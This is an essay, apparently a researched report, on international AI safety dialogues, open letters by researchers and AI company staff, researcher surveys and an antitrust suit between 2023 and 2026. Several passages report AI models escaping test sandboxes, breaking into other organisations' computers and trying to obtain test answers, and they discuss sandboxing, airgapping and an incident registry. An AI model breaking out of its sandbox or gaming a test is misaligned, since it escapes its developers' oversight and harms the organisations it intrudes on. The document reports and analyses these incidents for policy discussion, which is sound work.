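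Older unofficial talks have a similar problem. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a US-China track-two dialogue on AI and national security. In November 2024, when that dialogue was about five years old, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experts had time to help prepare for such an agreement, but neither president had to give up anything, since neither was proposing to let AI make those decisions.

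In the West, the London signatories got part of what they wanted. In June President Trump ordered agencies to design a system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The scientists had asked for legal obligations, but the system is voluntary and the order rejects mandatory licensing.

Other evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments remain far apart. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each sees the other as the problem. Xi opened the July conference in Shanghai in person. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States sent only working-level officials to the UN's Global Dialogue that month, and that its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

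### Doubts about the dialogues

The convenors gathered people who were already willing to discuss extreme risks with their counterparts. At least five people, including Bengio, Russell and Yao, signed all of the first four statements. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), which broadly favours such exchanges, warns that some scientists bring political bias to their work and that a few states, companies and prominent individuals dominate high-level meetings. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers believe. Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the arms controllers Adler studied did not represent American opinion either, and that a small group can still develop a proposal for others to judge.

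Access to decision-makers is a more serious difficulty. The organisers describe two meetings with senior Chinese officials and a session in Venice with policymakers and a former president of Ireland, but no comparable meeting with senior American officials. Adler's experts, by contrast, worked inside the government that had to adopt their idea. The IDAIS scientists seem to have better access to officials in Beijing than in Washington, where a proposal that Chinese officials welcome may attract suspicion.

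Scientists at state-linked institutions are useful because officials listen to them, but they probably cannot sign a text that those officials strongly oppose. Chatham House shares Haas's concern that policymakers can use experts for their own purposes. A government could host a dialogue and praise its statement while continuing to race, and a company could let its chief executive sign while delaying its own framework.

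Former American officials defended the official talks to Chow by saying that they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may reassure sceptics in Congress, but if each side treats the talks as a source of intelligence, the other has good reason to reveal less. Scientists face the same problem when they compare tests for dangerous AI abilities. The verification methods proposed in Venice would help, because each side could confirm a particular claim without seeing the rest of the other's work. Researchers still have to show that such methods work on real AI systems, and both governments would have to let inspectors or monitoring devices into their data centres.

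## Joint statements by researchers and AI company staff, 2023 to 2026

The scientists at these dialogues discussed their statements in person before signing them. For most open letters, by contrast, a few people write the text and hundreds or thousands of others sign it without meeting or changing it. Such a letter contains no new research but is useful for showing how many people hold a view and who they are.

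### Making a private opinion public

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company all think development is moving too fast, and each would say so if at least four colleagues did the same. Nobody wants to speak first, so all ten stay silent, and each takes the silence to mean the others are content. If an organiser collects their names privately and publishes the list, all ten can speak at once. Their worry then becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it too.

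The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023 to create this kind of common knowledge, because people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. According to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the organisers also hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. In 2026 John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees.

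Signing a statement with others does not make everyone feel safe enough to be named. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the employees' list saved on the day it appeared. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) had withheld their names, so they counted toward the total but their colleagues could not identify them.

### From a pause to a registry

The table compares seven statements. The Future of Life Institute issued the sixth alone, and the others carried lists of signatures.

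| Date | Organiser | Signatories | Demand | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | More than 30,000, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Wide attention; Britain announced its AI summit the next month |
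| September 2025 | The French Center for AI Safety and partners | More than 200 experts and public figures | International red lines by the end of 2026 | No treaty |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Hundreds at release, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No ban |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,386 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
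| September 2026 | Future of Life Institute | None besides the institute | Licences, liability and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves | Companies continued to automate their research |
| October 2026 | University researchers | About 400, from 34 countries | Containment standards, an incident registry and an international body | No such body |

The pause letter called for a specific, immediate action, which was not taken. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety warned of a danger but proposed no remedy. From 2025, signatories again asked governments to act, first by setting limits and then by building tools and institutions. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 helped make the later demands more specific, because signatories could point to a particular failure and propose procedures to guard against it.

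The journalist Maria Ressa announced the call for red lines at the United Nations, according to CoinGeek, five months before joining the UN's scientific panel on AI. The phrase "red lines" had appeared in the Beijing dialogue's March 2024 statement. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a possible path to a treaty, in which countries draft their own red lines, scientists publish standards that others can verify, and international forums endorse them before negotiations begin. The signatories also mentioned mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children, combining concerns that the ethics and safety communities often treat separately.

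Governments have since adopted some of this language. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a September 2026 declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. But the summer's break-ins were a more immediate reason for the declaration than the joint statements were, and it is not the enforceable agreement that the statements' signatories wanted.

### What a short text gains and loses

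The 2023 statement on extinction was 22 words long. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

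Both supporters of a ban and people who wanted only more research could sign this sentence. The Puerto Rico letter of 2015 had gained support in a similar way. Each extra demand gives some readers a reason to refuse. If every demand put off a fifth of potential signatories, independently of the others, a letter with five demands would keep only about a third of them (0.8 to the power 5). But an official who read the 22 words would have learned only that prominent people were worried, not which law to write.

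The Future of Life Institute could be much more specific in September 2026 than in a joint statement because it needed nobody else's signature. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called for requiring licences before companies develop or release a model, holding executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and excluding unsafe companies from national markets. He also wanted to halt *recursive self-improvement*, the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Many signatories of the institute's earlier statements might support these measures, but this text cannot show how many.

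A short text can also leave readers unsure what its signatories want. The October 2025 statement concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described it as a call to suspend development of artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that does many tasks better than people. A ban on artificial general intelligence would stop companies much earlier than a ban on superintelligence.

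### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their argument has five steps.

1. The companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. AI systems might then improve faster than people can understand or control them.
3. Governments, companies and the public may therefore need time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
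4. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
5. The world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all the leading developers together.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

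They also did not describe the tools or say what should trigger their use. A technical tool might let one country check how much computing power another uses to train models. A governance tool might be a rule about who decides to slow down and on what evidence.

The vagueness was partly deliberate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the drafters could hardly have said more without losing signatures. They distinguished preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, preferred "pace" to "pause", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. They also presented the request as an extension of existing work to monitor new models, which Mowshowitz reads as an appeal to the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters his company had helped shape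 the language.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too cautious. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares complained that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures when a signatory meant the end of humanity. He wanted the employees to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have deterred many signatories. If he was right, the statement reflects what 1,386 people were willing to say jointly, and many of them may privately believe something stronger.

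### Why rivals' employees signed together

Axios compares the companies' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented numbers below illustrate how good each outcome is for one company.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
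| The company races | 4 | 2 |

The company gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Even if the company learns that the rival is also worried, it still does better by racing. The company needs a rule that applies to both and a way to check that the rival obeys it, which is roughly what the signatories asked for.

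Common knowledge is more useful if the companies fear an accident more than they want to win. If racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth only 2, because it might end in disaster, a company would prefer to slow down when it expects its rival to do the same. A credible public statement could help create that expectation. Schulman seems to have hoped for something like this, since he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

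The signatures do not show which situation the companies are in, because signing required their employers to give up very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their staff were not defying management. A New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company's support for a specific, enforceable limit on its own research would be better evidence.

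Readers of Mowshowitz's article also disagreed about what such a letter can achieve. One doubted that employees could change American foreign policy and thought they had the most influence over their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back as chief executive. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials do not know which issues matter and that credible public signals make it politically safer for them to act.

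Company leaders became more outspoken after July. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and other major developers backed the call, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Later that month Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards for testing models. The day before, however, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. That month's White House accord relied on voluntary measures by American companies and did not grant the employees' main request.

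### The scientists' letter on containment

In October 2026 about 400 scientists published a letter with a narrower concern, *containment*, which means keeping a model inside the environment where its developers are testing it. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told Riehl that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

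Developers usually test a model's hacking skills in a *sandbox*, a set of computers closed off so that it can do no harm. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, and tried to get the answers to their test. The signatories wanted developers to use stronger sandboxes for such models immediately, including *airgapping*, which means disconnecting the computers from the internet. An airgap would have blocked the route OpenAI's models took, but it makes some tests less realistic and cannot protect anyone from a model already working online for customers.

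Reuters reports that the signatories also wanted independent oversight, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Their proposed international body would have two tasks:

- It would set common containment standards, so that a company could not save money by testing dangerous models in a weaker sandbox than its rivals use.
- It would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, so that developers could learn from each other's failures and outsiders could hold them to account.

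The summer's events support the case for a registry. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and it found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) adds that Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models. If developers had been sharing reports in April, OpenAI might have checked its sandboxes before July. But nobody could have reported the April incidents until Anthropic noticed them, so a registry also depends on companies monitoring their own tests.

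The letter went further than the employees' statement by naming an institution and its tasks, but it did not specify how the body would inspect companies or punish those that hid an incident. Shortly before the letter appeared, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and include a way to report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

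### Were the break-ins engineering failures?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the letter. Two weeks earlier he had blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). The headline of his interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, sums up his view of the larger danger.

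LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with much of what the scientists proposed. If sandboxes leak, engineers should build better ones, and a common standard would help them. People can support that standard whether they fear extinction or only an attack on a hospital. LeCun's account makes an international regulator harder to justify, since companies already have good reasons to fix a fault that embarrasses them.

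A flaw in the sandbox explains how OpenAI's models got out, but not why they broke into another company's computers when nobody had told them to. LeCun could reply that engineers had set the models the goal of a high test score without ruling out enough ways of reaching it. That would also be an engineering failure, but better sandboxes could only contain the behaviour, not correct it. The degree of concern warranted would then depend on whether engineers can correct such behaviour as quickly as the models become more capable, which the break-ins alone cannot show.

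### Who signs and who does not

Open letters record support but not opposition. An employee who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier* may have disagreed with it, feared the consequences of signing, or never heard of it. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees, to the nearest hundred |
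|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| Together | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

Anthropic employed 21% of these people, but its staff provided half of the signatures. The difference is unsurprising, because the company was founded by people worried about AI risk and attracts employees who share that worry. DeepMind's share is probably too high, because the list also includes people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The count dates from the day of publication, and more people signed later.

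Senior researchers were much better represented. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines all signed, and Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers concentrated on well-known people. That would be sensible for a letter meant to impress a government, but the best-known signatories are weak evidence of what ordinary employees think. None of the main signatories came from xAI.

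Many of the same people sign repeatedly. At least seven of the first 20 people on the 2026 list had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Amodei, Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. Some had changed employers, such as Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, who signed as Berkeley professors in 2023 and as executives of Google and Meta in 2026. Their second signatures show that they were still worried after joining large companies, but do not increase the number of worried experts. Meta's executives had been notably absent in 2023.

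Letters also compete with one another, and an official can probably find one with impressive signatories for almost any policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists two others from about the same week in July. In one, economists asked for stronger regulation, and in the other, Nvidia and other technology companies urged the government not to ban open-source models. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies in September.

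Some coalitions rely on broad political support rather than expertise. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America. Their support shows legislators that concern about AI crosses party lines, but it is not evidence about how AI systems will behave.

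### What surveys of researchers find

Surveys, unlike joint statements, also record the views of people who disagree. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers in 2019 who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Of these, 68% thought AI safety, broadly defined, should be given higher priority. They placed the most trust in scientific associations and international research organisations, and little in the military. Calls for an international body are therefore consistent with opinions that researchers held well before the recent letters.

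Selection affects surveys too. The true figure could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the researchers who ignored the invitation shared the majority's view on safety, to about 94%, if all of them did. It is probably much closer to 68%, but a low response rate leaves room for error because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A large majority again wanted more safety research, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. The signatories of the 2023 statement thus expressed a worry that many of their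 colleagues took seriously, while those who asked for a pause had much weaker grounds for claiming to represent the field.

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by Severin Field, examines the reasons for such disagreement through a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals may all seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

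Field concludes that better communication should begin with clear terms. That might help, but skeptics could be unfamiliar with the subject because they find it unconvincing and have little reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain the skepticism of LeCun, who has argued publicly about these ideas for years.

All three surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, and none included a question about a registry or tools for slowing AI, so they cannot show how many researchers now support the latest letters.

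### The antitrust suit

Joint statements by competitors also carry a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, an Associated Press report of September 2026, describes a suit by people who pay for chatbots, who allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported an AI slowdown. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers could lose out if companies agreed to improve their products more slowly.

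The subscribers have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who each say that slowing down would be wise have not necessarily agreed to do it, although a court may consider their public remarks as evidence of a private agreement. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the government, so its signatories probably face less legal risk than companies that negotiated a slowdown among themselves. Companies would take on more risk if they began designing ways to coordinate on their own, as Schulman hoped.

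Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law as one of the difficulties when he signed the July statement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Amodei and Altman may have had different kinds of work in mind. Rivals can usually share a method for securing a sandbox with little legal risk, but an agreement to delay new models would directly limit competition.

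The suit could discourage executives from speaking even if the subscribers lose, because their lawyers may advise them to keep such opinions private. Official guidance on what companies may discuss would reduce their fear of speaking. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question would welcome such guidance but opposed a formal exemption.
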